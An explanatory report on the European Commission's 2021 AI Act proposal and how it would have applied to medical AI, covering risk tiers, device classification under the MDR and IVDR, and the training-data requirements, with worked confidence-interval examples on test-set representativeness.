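# The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act: what it meant for AI in health care and radiation safety

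## What did the Commission propose in April 2021?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, began as a proposal, COM(2021) 206, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, put forward on 21 April 2021. The Commission wanted one set of rules for almost every sector, graded by risk. The rules would ban a few uses of AI, allow a larger group only after checks, and leave most alone. Much medical AI fell into the middle group. Before selling software that looks for tumours on a scan or helps to plan radiotherapy, a company would have had to meet new requirements on data, documentation and human control.

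The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, rewrote parts of the Commission's 2021 text ("the draft") and adopted the result in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 ("the AI Act"). They changed it again in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ("the 2026 amendment"). The draft's basic structure survived both sets of changes. The Commission had attached general rules on AI to the product-safety law that medical devices already had to meet, rather than writing a separate chapter on medicine. Most of what the draft meant for hospitals, manufacturers and patients follows from that choice.

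### Why the Commission acted

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document that made the case for legislation on the grounds that existing law handled some features of AI badly.

Opacity was the most familiar of them. People often cannot tell why a system that has learned from examples produced a particular result, a problem the White Paper calls the "black box-effect". An inspector may then be unable to tell how a decision was made, and so whether anyone broke a rule. An injured person who sues has the same difficulty, because neither the claimant nor the court can read the evidence inside the system.

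AI also depends on the data its developers give it. The Commission's example was a system trained only or mainly on data from men, which works less well for women. The White Paper acknowledges that people are biased too, but a flaw in a widely used system affects everyone it assesses, without the social controls that restrain a biased person.

The last difficulty is that AI products change. Product-safety law mainly covers the risks present when a manufacturer puts a product on the market. But software receives updates, and some systems keep learning in use, so a product in its third year at a hospital may differ from the version that was assessed.

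The Commission also complained that general product-safety law covered goods but not services, including health services, and that lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on its own counted as a product. Software that its maker intended for medical purposes was already a medical device under EU law, so the argument for new legislation was weaker for medicine than for, say, recruitment software, which no product law covered. The remaining argument for medicine was that device law had no rules written for machine learning to address opacity, biased data and changes after sale.

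The proposal also had an economic motive, which provided its main legal basis. Member states had begun to act alone. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme for AI, Denmark had launched a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation. The European Commission feared that companies would soon face different rules in each country. It based the draft on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the single market, and added Article 16, on data protection, for the rules on biometric identification. The EU has only narrow powers over how member states run their health services, so a law based on Article 114 has much more scope to regulate which products may be sold than how doctors treat people.

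The White Paper drew 1,215 responses. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the introduction to the draft, a large majority saw gaps in the law or a need for new law, while several respondents warned against duplication and conflicting obligations. Medical device makers would repeat that warning for years. The Commission then compared a voluntary label, a sector-by-sector approach, binding rules for high-risk AI only, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first impact assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a revised one on 21 March 2021, a month before publication. On publication day, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, summed up the aim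 as "trust is a must, not a nice to have" in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021).

### The levels of risk

Article 3 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I and that can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The list included machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, as well as expert systems with hand-written rules and ordinary statistical methods. Legislators dropped the list from the final AI Act and made the ability to infer outputs from inputs the defining feature of an AI system.

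**Prohibited practices.** In Article 5 the Commission proposed to ban four things:

- subliminal manipulation that is likely to cause harm
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerability through age or disability
- "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child

None of these is a medical use. The list has since grown to nine practices, according to the European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*. The 2026 amendment added the newest ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) places consensual medical applications, including mammograms, outside this ban.

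The Commission would have let companies sell high-risk AI systems only after an assessment against mandatory requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. A system could qualify as high-risk under either Annex III or Article 6(1). Annex III named eight areas of use, including education, employment, policing and border control. Health care was not one of the eight, although software that dispatches emergency services appeared under "essential services". Almost all high-risk medical AI qualified under Article 6(1), which covered AI in products that already needed an outside assessor under EU safety law. The draft's treatment of medical software therefore depended largely on how device law classed it.

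**Transparency duties.** Article 52 required that people be told they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious, and set similar duties for emotion recognition and deepfakes. The Commission had in mind systems such as a hospital chatbot that books appointments. These duties applied whether or not a system was also high-risk, which is why descriptions of the draft disagree on the number of tiers. The Commission's memorandum lists three levels of risk, while eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early summary in a journal of European criminal law, lists four.

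The draft placed no obligations on **the remaining systems**, such as spam filters, but their makers could sign up to a voluntary code of conduct. Data-protection law still applied to these systems, and general product-safety law remained as a safety net.

The AI Act kept this scheme and added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, the large models behind today's chatbots. The Commission had not foreseen these duties in 2021.

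### The product-safety model

Since the 1980s, the EU has divided the work of deciding whether products such as X-ray machines can be sold among legislators, standards bodies, manufacturers and independent assessors. No government agency licenses the machines. The current version of this system dates from 2008 and is called the New Legislative Framework. The Commission's proposal adopted nearly all of it for AI.

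EU device law requires diagnostic equipment that emits ionising radiation to produce an image good enough for the medical purpose while exposing patients and staff to as little radiation as possible. Lawyers call this type of rule an essential requirement. It states only what the equipment must achieve and contains no figures.

The figures come from technical standards. For instance, engineers on European standards committees agree how much radiation may leak through the housing of an X-ray tube and how a laboratory should measure it. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement. Manufacturers may use other technical solutions, but they must then prove that these are good enough.

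A manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment before it first sells a product. Makers of low-risk products carry out the assessment themselves. An X-ray machine is not low-risk, so its manufacturer must have a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, examine the technical file and the company's quality management. If the notified body finds them satisfactory, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the machine. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets the EU rules that apply to it. Member states may not then keep the machine out without good reason.

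After the sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. They can demand documents, test products and order a manufacturer to withdraw or recall them.

If the manufacturer added AI that chose the exposure settings for each patient, and its failure could endanger the patient, the same notified body would have checked the draft's AI requirements in the same procedure. A single CE marking would have covered both sets of rules. The maker of the X-ray machine would have been responsible for the AI inside it even if another firm had written the software, as long as that firm did not market it separately. The European Commission said it wanted to avoid a second assessment. The AI requirements would have applied directly to medical devices, but for cars and aircraft, which follow older approval systems, the Commission promised only to take the requirements into account when it next wrote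 rules for those sectors.

The model suits AI less well than it suits an X-ray tube, whose leakage two competent laboratories can measure and agree on. Article 15 of the draft asked for "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 10 for training data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The Commission left most of the work of turning these requirements into tests to standards committees, but it could write "common specifications" itself if standards were missing or inadequate. No harmonised standards for these requirements existed in 2021, and they were still late by 2026. The European Parliament and Council gave that delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

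### Who would have done what

The draft defined a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that develops software to find lung nodules on CT scans and sells it to a hospital under its own name is therefore the provider, and it would still be the provider if it had commissioned the code from someone else. Most duties in the draft fell on the provider, including the conformity assessment and the monitoring of the product after sale.

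The hospital is the user, meaning the organisation or professional that operates the system under its own authority. A radiologist in private practice would also be a user. Users had lighter duties than providers, chiefly to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep records. The term "user" misleads many readers, and the final AI Act replaced it with "deployer". Patients are neither providers nor users, and Article 3 of the proposal defined no separate role for them.

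The draft covered foreign providers that sold AI systems in the EU, and systems operated abroad if someone used their output in the EU. If a hospital in Lyon had sent its scans to a reading service on another continent, the rules would have covered that service's AI. Importers, distributors and the EU representatives of foreign firms had smaller roles, mostly to ensure that someone within the authorities' jurisdiction could provide the required documents.

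Each member state would have to name its authorities. One would designate and supervise notified bodies, another would police the market, and a national supervisory authority would coordinate their work and represent the country on a new European Artificial Intelligence Board. Governments could give these jobs to existing agencies, so a country's medical device regulator might also have supervised the AI in those devices. The European Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts. This was a small number for a law covering uses from credit scoring to radiotherapy, and the Commission assumed that much of the expertise already existed.

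### The laws already in place

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), governs equipment, implants and software for diagnosing, monitoring or treating patients. It replaced directives from the early 1990s and began to apply on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission published the draft AI Act, so manufacturers were already dealing with one large change when the proposal appeared. The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and a notified body takes part in the assessment from class IIa upward. "High-risk" has a different meaning in each law. The draft would have called many devices high-risk that the MDR places in a middle class, but the Commission stated in recital 31 that this label was not meant to move a device up the MDR's scale.

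A related law, Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR), covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood, tissue and other samples taken from the body. It has applied since 26 May 2022 and sorts devices into classes A to D. Software that grades a tumour from a digital image of a tissue slide falls under the IVDR, while software that measures the same tumour on a CT scan falls under the MDR. The draft AI Act treated the two regulations alike.

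The Basic Safety Standards Directive (2013/59/Euratom) protects workers, the public and patients against ionising radiation. It governs whether and how a hospital may use an X-ray machine on a particular person, while the MDR governs whether a company may sell the machine. Each exposure must do more good than harm (justification), and the dose must be as low as the medical purpose allows (optimisation). Hospitals must also involve a medical physics expert, a specialist in dosimetry, equipment and patient dose, to a degree that depends on the risk of the procedure. The directive is based on the Euratom Treaty of 1957, under which the Council sets radiation standards and only consults the Parliament. The draft AI Act was based on the ordinary EU treaties, under which the Parliament and Council legislate together. The draft was also a regulation, which applies directly, whereas a directive takes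 effect through national laws that vary from country to country. The Commission did not include the directive in Annex II, the list of product laws that the draft would work through. A radiology department would therefore have had to follow two sets of rules that were not written with each other in mind.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published the draft on 21 April 2021 and proposed that most of it should apply two years after entry into force. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and their negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The AI Act appeared in the *Official Journal* on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules were to apply in stages, with those for AI in medical devices starting on 2 August 2027. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the law and postpone parts of it. According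 to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators hurried the proposal through because many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. They signed the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices and in vitro diagnostics now apply from 2 August 2028.

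## Which medical AI systems would have counted as high-risk?

Article 6(1) of the draft, the usual route into the high-risk group for medical AI, set two conditions, and an AI system had to meet both:

- The system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex II, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale or into service.

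Section A of Annex II listed twelve product laws, covering goods such as toys, lifts and pressure equipment. The MDR was eleventh and the IVDR twelfth. Under both, the independent body is a notified body.

Most medical AI is a product in its own right. Software that searches a scan for signs of cancer has a medical purpose, so it is a medical device whether it runs on a hospital server, in the cloud or inside the scanner. The "safety component" route matters for AI that has no medical purpose of its own but works inside a device that does. Article 3(14) defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that stops the rotating arm of a radiotherapy machine before it hits the patient would be an example. Such AI would have counted as high-risk if the machine needed assessment by a notified body.

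Under Article 6(1), AI in a medical device was high-risk if the device's class under the MDR or IVDR required assessment by a notified body. The article contained no separate test of how dangerous the AI was, so it did not matter how independently the software acted, how many patients it affected or what kind of algorithm it used.

The class depends in turn on the intended purpose, which manufacturers set themselves in their labels, instructions and advertising. *Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector* (Van Oirschot and Ooms, 2022), a report for the non-profit Health Action International, gives the example of an app that works out a woman's fertile days from her temperature and menstrual dates. If the company sells it to couples who want a child, it is a class I device and needs no notified body. Even with identical code, the app would belong to class IIb if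 the company sold it as contraception, and the draft would have made it high-risk.

### How device law classes software

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, and medical purposes include predicting, diagnosing and treating disease. Its potential for harm is not considered at this stage. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member states' representatives, states this in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025). A rota program falls outside the MDR even if it could leave a ward dangerously short of nurses, because staff planning is not a medical purpose. Software that sharpens an image to support a doctor's decision is a device, while software that alters the image only for appearance or file compatibility usually is not.

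Once software is a device, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR determines its class:

- **Class III:** software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where those decisions may cause death or an irreversible decline in health.
- **Class IIb:** the same, where the decisions may cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery. Software that monitors vital signs also belongs here if a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger.
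- **Class IIa:** all other software that informs diagnosis or treatment, or that monitors processes in the body.
- **Class I:** everything else.

This leaves little medical AI in class I, since medical AI is mainly used to inform diagnosis or treatment. The phrase "may cause" also pushes software into higher classes, because it covers possible harm without setting a threshold for how likely that harm must be. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported an example from the MDCG's guidance that puts software for diagnosing cancer in class III. If several rules fit the same device, the strictest one applies.

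A notified body takes part in assessing class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments, although Van Oirschot and Ooms treated the whole class as exempt from outside assessment. In a table for the final AI Act, which kept both conditions of Article 6(1), the MDCG (2025) counts these devices as meeting the assessment condition. For software, only the measuring function is likely to matter. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the same guidance confirms that the AI Act can also apply to the products in Annex XVI of the MDR, which have no medical purpose but resemble medical devices, such as lasers for hair removal.

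The IVDR's classes run from A, which includes general laboratory instruments and specimen containers, to D, which includes tests that screen donated blood for dangerous infections. Tests for cancer generally belong to class C, so software that grades a tumour from a digital tissue slide would too. A notified body assesses products in class B and above, but in class A it assesses only sterile products. Sterility does not apply to software, so under the IVDR only class A software would not have counted as high-risk.

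### Six products

The table applies these rules to six typical products. A manufacturer's exact claims could move any of the devices up or down a class.

| Product | Position under device law | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for cancer on mammograms | MDR class IIa at least, probably III | Yes | It informs a diagnosis, and a missed cancer can kill |
| Alarm that warns ward staff of sepsis | MDR class IIb or III | Yes | It monitors vital signs for immediate danger and may guide treatment |
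| Phone app that estimates the risk of a skin lesion | MDR class IIa to III | Yes | It informs a diagnosis, even though a consumer uses it |
| Wellness tracker that gives advice on exercise and sleep | Not a medical device | No | Its purpose is lifestyle, not medicine |
| Prediction tool that a hospital builds for its own patients | Medical device under the in-house exemption | No | No notified body takes part |
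| Bed-planning tool | Not a medical device, or MDR class I | No | It serves management and does not inform the treatment of a patient |

Van Oirschot and Ooms put a skin-lesion app in class IIa, but the MDCG's cancer example suggests class III if the app looks for melanoma. The difference would have mattered a good deal to the manufacturer under the MDR, where class III devices face the closest examination. The draft Act would have treated the app as high-risk in either class, because its test was whether a device required a notified body, and every class from IIa upward does.

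A single feature can make part of a wellness tracker a medical device. The MDCG counts a smartwatch app as medical device software if it warns the wearer of irregular heartbeats in order to detect an arrhythmia. Under Rule 11, that app is in class IIa or higher. The same watch could therefore have run a high-risk AI system alongside a sleep coach that the high-risk rules didn't cover.

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make devices for its own use without a CE marking or a notified body. Among other conditions, it must not transfer the device to another legal entity, and it must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Article 6 of the Commission's proposal did not mention such devices, but it covered medical devices only if they needed third-party assessment, which would have excluded these. The MDCG reads the final AI Act in the same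 way. A sepsis alarm from a company would thus have been high-risk, but one written by the hospital's own data team would not, even though fewer outsiders had examined it. The exemption is defensible when a team builds a tool for patients it knows and can correct it quickly, but less so when a large hospital group runs one model at many sites as a single legal entity.

Bed-planning tools are harder to classify under device law than under the draft Act. Van Oirschot and Ooms discuss a system that predicts which heart patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that managers can plan intensive care capacity. They consider it a class I device because it predicts disease. One could also argue that planning capacity is not a medical purpose, just as the MDCG holds that staff planning is not. The system would not have been high-risk under either reading.

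### Did the draft treat ordinary statistics as AI?

These rules applied only to software that met the proposal's definition of an AI system. The definition relied on a list of techniques in Annex I, which included machine learning, expert systems and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Article 4 allowed the Commission to update the list without a new law. According to the Commission, most respondents who commented on the definition before the proposal wanted it to be narrow, clear and precise. Critics of the draft objected that the statistical entry covered software that few people would call AI.

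The MDCG's examples of medical device software include a prenatal screening program that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome from the mother's age, markers in her blood and an ultrasound scan. Such programs typically start with the average risk at the mother's age and adjust it for each test result, which is a form of Bayesian estimation. Clinics were using this method long before anyone marketed it as AI. The draft would have made such a program an AI system, and a high-risk one if its device class required assessment by a notified body.

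The usual defence of the broad definition of AI, that it settled very little on its own, is weaker for medicine than for other fields. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the design a hybrid because the Commission combined a broad definition with specified categories and uses. A retailer's sales forecast might count as AI, but it would not be high-risk, so its owner would have had almost nothing to do. But nearly all software that informs a diagnosis needs assessment by a notified body, so the high-risk categories exclude little of it, and the maker of a simple risk calculator would have depended on the definition alone to stay outside the law.

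Whether the law should have covered simple statistical formulas depends on which of the Commission's concerns it was meant to address. A formula with five coefficients is not opaque and does not change after sale. But if it is fitted only to data from men, it may work badly for women, as a neural network trained on the same data might. A narrow definition would also have given companies a reason to describe their products as statistics rather than AI.

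Member states took up the question early, and eighteen of them sent written comments in October 2021. The first compromise text from the Council of the EU covered only Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, which together determined most of the draft's scope. The final AI Act defines an AI system by its use of inference instead of by a list of techniques, and adds that the system works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as a hand-coded dosing chart. A risk score fitted to patient data is harder to classify, since the definition sets no minimum level of inference.

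### Health in Annex III

Annex III offered a separate way into the high-risk group, which did not depend on device law. Two of its entries concerned health or care directly, both under the heading of essential services:

- **Emergency dispatch (point 5(c)):** AI that sends out emergency services, including medical aid, or sets the order in which they go.
- **Public benefits (point 5(a)):** AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim it.

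Software that helps an authority decide on a disability allowance would have been high-risk under point 5(a), even though it does not diagnose anyone. The European Commission reasoned that applicants usually depend on the benefit and are in a weak position relative to the authority. The draft did not say whether "services" in that point included medical treatment. It also left private health insurance off the high-risk list, though it included credit scoring.

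Legislators filled several of these gaps. In the final AI Act, the entry on public benefits includes health care services. Other entries cover the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Legislators also provided that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

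### The gaps that Health Action International found

Van Oirschot and Ooms concluded in February 2022 that the line between high-risk and other health AI was arbitrary. They objected partly to classifying products by the provider's stated purpose, which they argued does not reveal how people will use a product or what harm may follow. The draft required providers to consider foreseeable misuse only for systems that were already high-risk, so nobody had to check whether users of a "wellness" app were treating its output as medical advice. They wanted the classification to be based on foreseeable use, as judged by an outside party, an idea they took from the European consumer organisation ANEC.

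They also listed products that the draft would have missed or left in doubt:

- **Consumer products:** apps and wearables for fitness, mental health, pregnancy or "resistance to stress", which may make unrealistic claims or give harmful advice.
- **Borderline products:** gene tests that report health predispositions, diaries for blood glucose, and apps that recommend treatment for common skin conditions. In several cases the authors could not tell from the provider's website whether the product had a CE marking as a medical device.
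- **Tools that work on the health system:** software for staffing and planning, which can affect many patients by changing where resources go.
- **Drug development:** AI that searches for new medicines, recruits patients for trials or guides pharmaceutical marketing.

The gap for drug development looked likely to widen after the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed in November 2021 to exclude AI systems whose sole purpose was research and development. The final AI Act contains an exclusion of this kind for scientific research.

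They considered Annex III a poor remedy because Article 7 let the Commission add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and health care was not one of them. Article 7 did set that limit, but they may have overstated the obstacle. The area of "essential private services and public services" is broad enough that it could plausibly have covered a tool that allocates scarce treatment places, though it could not have covered a fitness app.

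The European Commission said in the memorandum to the draft that it wanted to impose burdens only where an AI system was likely to pose high risks, because higher compliance costs would raise prices and slow the spread of useful tools.

This answer is convincing for much of the AI that hospitals buy. Van Oirschot and Ooms's examples of unregulated AI include a program that streamlines insurance and billing and one that predicts which patients will miss a CT appointment. They wanted basic rules and an external audit for every AI system in the health sector, including these. Yet they warn in the same report that notified bodies lack the expertise, capacity and resources for the assessments they already face, so auditing billing software would have left less time for assessing AI that reads mammograms.

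The Commission's answer is less convincing for tools that allocate care. If a hospital double-books the slots of patients who a program predicts will miss their appointments, those who do come will wait longer, and they may be disproportionately poor or ill. No device has failed, so device law does little to help them. Van Oirschot and Ooms's fallback proposal, a "Healthcare" heading in Annex III, suits this problem better. They suggested grading systems by how much they influence the decision, the harm a wrong output could do, the urgency, and whether anyone could reverse the result. But the proposal would not have led to the external audit they wanted, because the draft let the providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves.

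### How later changes move the line

The final AI Act kept the Article 6(1) test, with the list of product laws now in Annex I. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" because the European Parliament and Council feared that the old definition would make AI high-risk just because it was part of a regulated product. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, automation, efficiency or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component.

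The change affects little medical AI. Software that reads mammograms is itself a device, so it never needed to be a safety component to count as high-risk. The new wording helps hardware makers who add minor functions, such as a program inside a CT scanner that predicts when a part will need servicing. AI that sets the radiation dose would remain high-risk, because the amendment still covers any system whose failure would endanger health or safety.

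Another new paragraph may keep some wellness products out of the high-risk category. A fitness watch with a wireless connection is radio equipment, which is also covered by the listed product laws, and it may need an outside assessment for reasons such as radio interference. Under the amendment, an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety does not satisfy the high-risk test.

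A change to device law could have a larger effect. In December 2025, as part of a wider reform of the MDR, the Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could fall into class I. If legislators adopt the proposal, a product that moves from class IIa to class I would normally no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer count as high-risk, even if Article 6(1) stayed the same. The most likely candidates are tools for less serious conditions. Software that detects cancer or sepsis would be much less likely to qualify for class I.

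## What would the makers of medical AI have had to build, test and document?

Before selling a high-risk product, a provider would have had to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and set up a quality management system (Article 17). After the sale, it would have had to monitor the product's performance (Article 61). Medical device makers already did much of this. In its response to the Commission's consultation, the trade association MedTech Europe (2021) pointed out that the MDR and IVDR had their own rules on risk management, quality management and technical documentation, which were similar in theme to the draft's but different in detail. The largest addition was Article 10, because device law had no rule about training data.

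### Risk management

Article 9 required a risk management system that ran for the whole life of the product. The provider had to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis as data came in after the product went on the market. It had to remove risks through design where possible, add controls for those it could not remove, and tell users about any that remained. For software that looks for lung nodules, the risks include a missed cancer, a false alarm that leads to a needless biopsy, and a radiologist who looks less carefully because the software is usually right.

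Device makers would have recognised these steps, because Annex I of the MDR sets out much the same ones and also calls risk management a "continuous iterative process". Many manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard on the risks of medical devices. Potočnik and Fujs (2025), in *Navigating uncharted waters*, a commentary on radiology AI, worry that the AI Act is so general on this point that one provider might follow ISO 14971 while another relies on an internal checklist. That seems unlikely for most medical AI, because a notified body already looks at the manufacturer's risk management under the MDR.

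The draft added fundamental rights to the risks providers had to consider. If a detector missed more cancers in one ethnic group than in others, the provider would have had to treat this as possible discrimination as well as a safety problem. Providers would also have had to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For example, a company that committed to finding at least 88% of cancers, with false alarms in no more than 8% of healthy patients, could not have switched to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

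The draft was arguably worse than the MDR on one point. The MDR lets a manufacturer weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients, whereas Article 9 required only that the remaining risk be "judged acceptable" and did not mention benefit. A detector that catches more cancers usually raises more false alarms too, and nobody can say how many false alarms are acceptable without considering how many more cancers it catches. Manufacturers would probably have interpreted "acceptable" as allowing them to consider benefit, but they would have had to justify that interpretation.

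In comments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from that November, Italy asked whether providers should judge foreseeable misuse by the technology already available or by ordinary progress. The answer matters for a product that stays in use for ten years.

Article 9 of the AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and the Act lets device makers include the work Article 9 requires in their existing risk management. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027.

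### Data "free of errors"

Machine-learning developers divide their data into three sets. The software learns from the training data. Developers use the validation data to adjust its settings and choose between versions, and hold back the test data to measure how well the finished version works. Article 10 covered all three. Providers would have had to manage how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, state what they assumed the data measured, look for biases, and identify gaps and ways to fill them.

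The data also had to suit the place where people would use the product. A detector trained on scans from new machines in university hospitals may do worse on a rural clinic's older machine, and the provider would have had to deal with that before selling the detector there. Software that follows hand-written rules instead of learning from data had to meet only the duties on data management.

The MDR sets no comparable standard for training data. It requires evidence that the finished device performs as intended, and a notified body may well ask about the training data when it judges that evidence.

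Most of the dispute was about one sentence in Article 10(3), which required all the data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". This was a problem in medical imaging, for example, where software learns from images labelled with the right answer, such as "cancer", "no cancer" or a radiologist's outline of a tumour. Nobody can supply tens of thousands of these labels without mistakes. Radiologists see only an image of the tissue, and two experienced radiologists sometimes disagree about the same image. A biopsy settles many cases, but doctors take one only when something looks suspicious, so most images labelled "no cancer" lack this check. A few of those patients do have cancer, which is found a year or two later. Outlines are even harder to get right, because many tumours have no sharp edge and so no correct outline.

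Potočnik and Fujs recommend having several radiologists agree on the labels. This removes individual slips, but not the mistakes that all of them make. If 98% of labels were right, to use an invented figure, a set of 50,000 images would contain 1,000 wrong ones. Software can often learn well despite a small share of errors in its training data, but errors in the test data distort its score. If 2 of the 100 "cancers" in a test are really harmless, perfect software will score 98%, and software that has learned the radiologists' mistakes may score 100%.

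The requirements also conflicted. Potočnik and Fujs want training data to include images with jewellery, hair, skin folds and motion blur, since these can hide a disease or look like one. A provider who deleted every flawed image would have made the data cleaner but less representative of a working hospital. "Complete" was even vaguer. It could mean that no entries are missing from the records, or that every relevant kind of patient appears in them. Potočnik and Fujs take it to include smoking history, symptoms, family history and, where available, scans from later years.

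The draft allowed a more lenient reading. In recital 44 the European Commission wrote that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. However, Article 8(2), which would have been binding, also required providers to take the intended purpose into account. A court would probably not have demanded perfect labels. But Article 10(3), read literally, set a standard that a company could not meet, and the company would have had to decide years in advance whether its data were good enough.

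Technology companies and trade associations objected that no large data set could satisfy the literal wording. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that put "to the best extent possible" before "free of errors and complete", to help make the requirements technically feasible. The Parliament wanted to require providers to vet their data for errors and make them as complete as possible. The AI Act combines these ideas by requiring data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as providers can make them in view of the system's purpose. The preamble, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, expressly applies this to labels.

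The new wording shifts attention from whether errors exist to what the provider did about them. A provider can show how many radiologists read each image, how often they disagreed, who settled the disagreements and how many diagnoses a biopsy confirmed. Read literally, the wording is still demanding, because a provider could nearly always pay one more radiologist to read the images.

### How many patients make a fair test?

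The word "representative" stayed, with only "sufficiently" added before it, and it may prove the harder requirement to meet. Potočnik and Fujs imagine a company that builds software to detect lung cancer on chest X-rays for the busiest public hospital in Berlin. They would want the company's data to cover the city's ethnic groups, income levels, exposure to air pollution, smoking habits (distinguishing a cigarette a day from a pack a day), types and stages of cancer, other illnesses, and makes of X-ray machine. They found no standard method for measuring whether a data set achieves this. A widely used checklist for research papers on imaging AI calls only for a description of how well the data match the intended patients.

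In an invented example, a company tests a cancer detector on scans from 100 patients with cancer, 10 of whom belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The software finds 90 of the 100 cancers, including 9 of the 10 in the minority. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, is therefore 90% both overall and in the minority.

These results are not equally reliable. With a different set of patients, the company would have obtained somewhat different numbers, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how far the true sensitivity could plausibly lie from the measured one. For a measured share p in n patients, a common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

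(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the software finds 90 of 100 cancers in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. If it finds 9 of 10 cancers in a minority group, the interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%. The software may work as well for the minority as for everyone else, or it may miss about four in ten of their cancers. If its true sensitivity in the minority were only 70%, it would still find at least nine of ten cancers in about 15% of such tests.

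In the next table, the measured sensitivity stays at 90% as the number of minority patients increases. The last column gives the size of the whole test if minority patients remain a tenth of it.

| Minority patients with cancer | Cancers found | 95% confidence interval | Patients with cancer in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59.6% to 98.2% | 100 |
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 500 |
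| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 4,000 |

The original test was representative in the everyday sense, because the minority's share of the test matched its share of the population. But the company could learn almost nothing about the minority from it. To learn as much about them as about the whole group, the company would need 100 minority patients with cancer, and therefore 1,000 patients with cancer in all if the minority's share stayed the same. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, the company would need scans from about 167,000 women.

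A cheaper method is to collect 90 extra cancers from the minority alone. The test would then contain 190 cancers, more than half of them from a tenth of the population, and the company would have to correct for this when calculating an overall figure. Article 10(3) seems to have allowed this, since providers could meet the standard by combining data sets, and the data needed "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on whom the software would be used. But the Commission did not specify whether "representative" meant the right proportions or enough patients in each group. It also did not set a minimum number or ask for confidence intervals.

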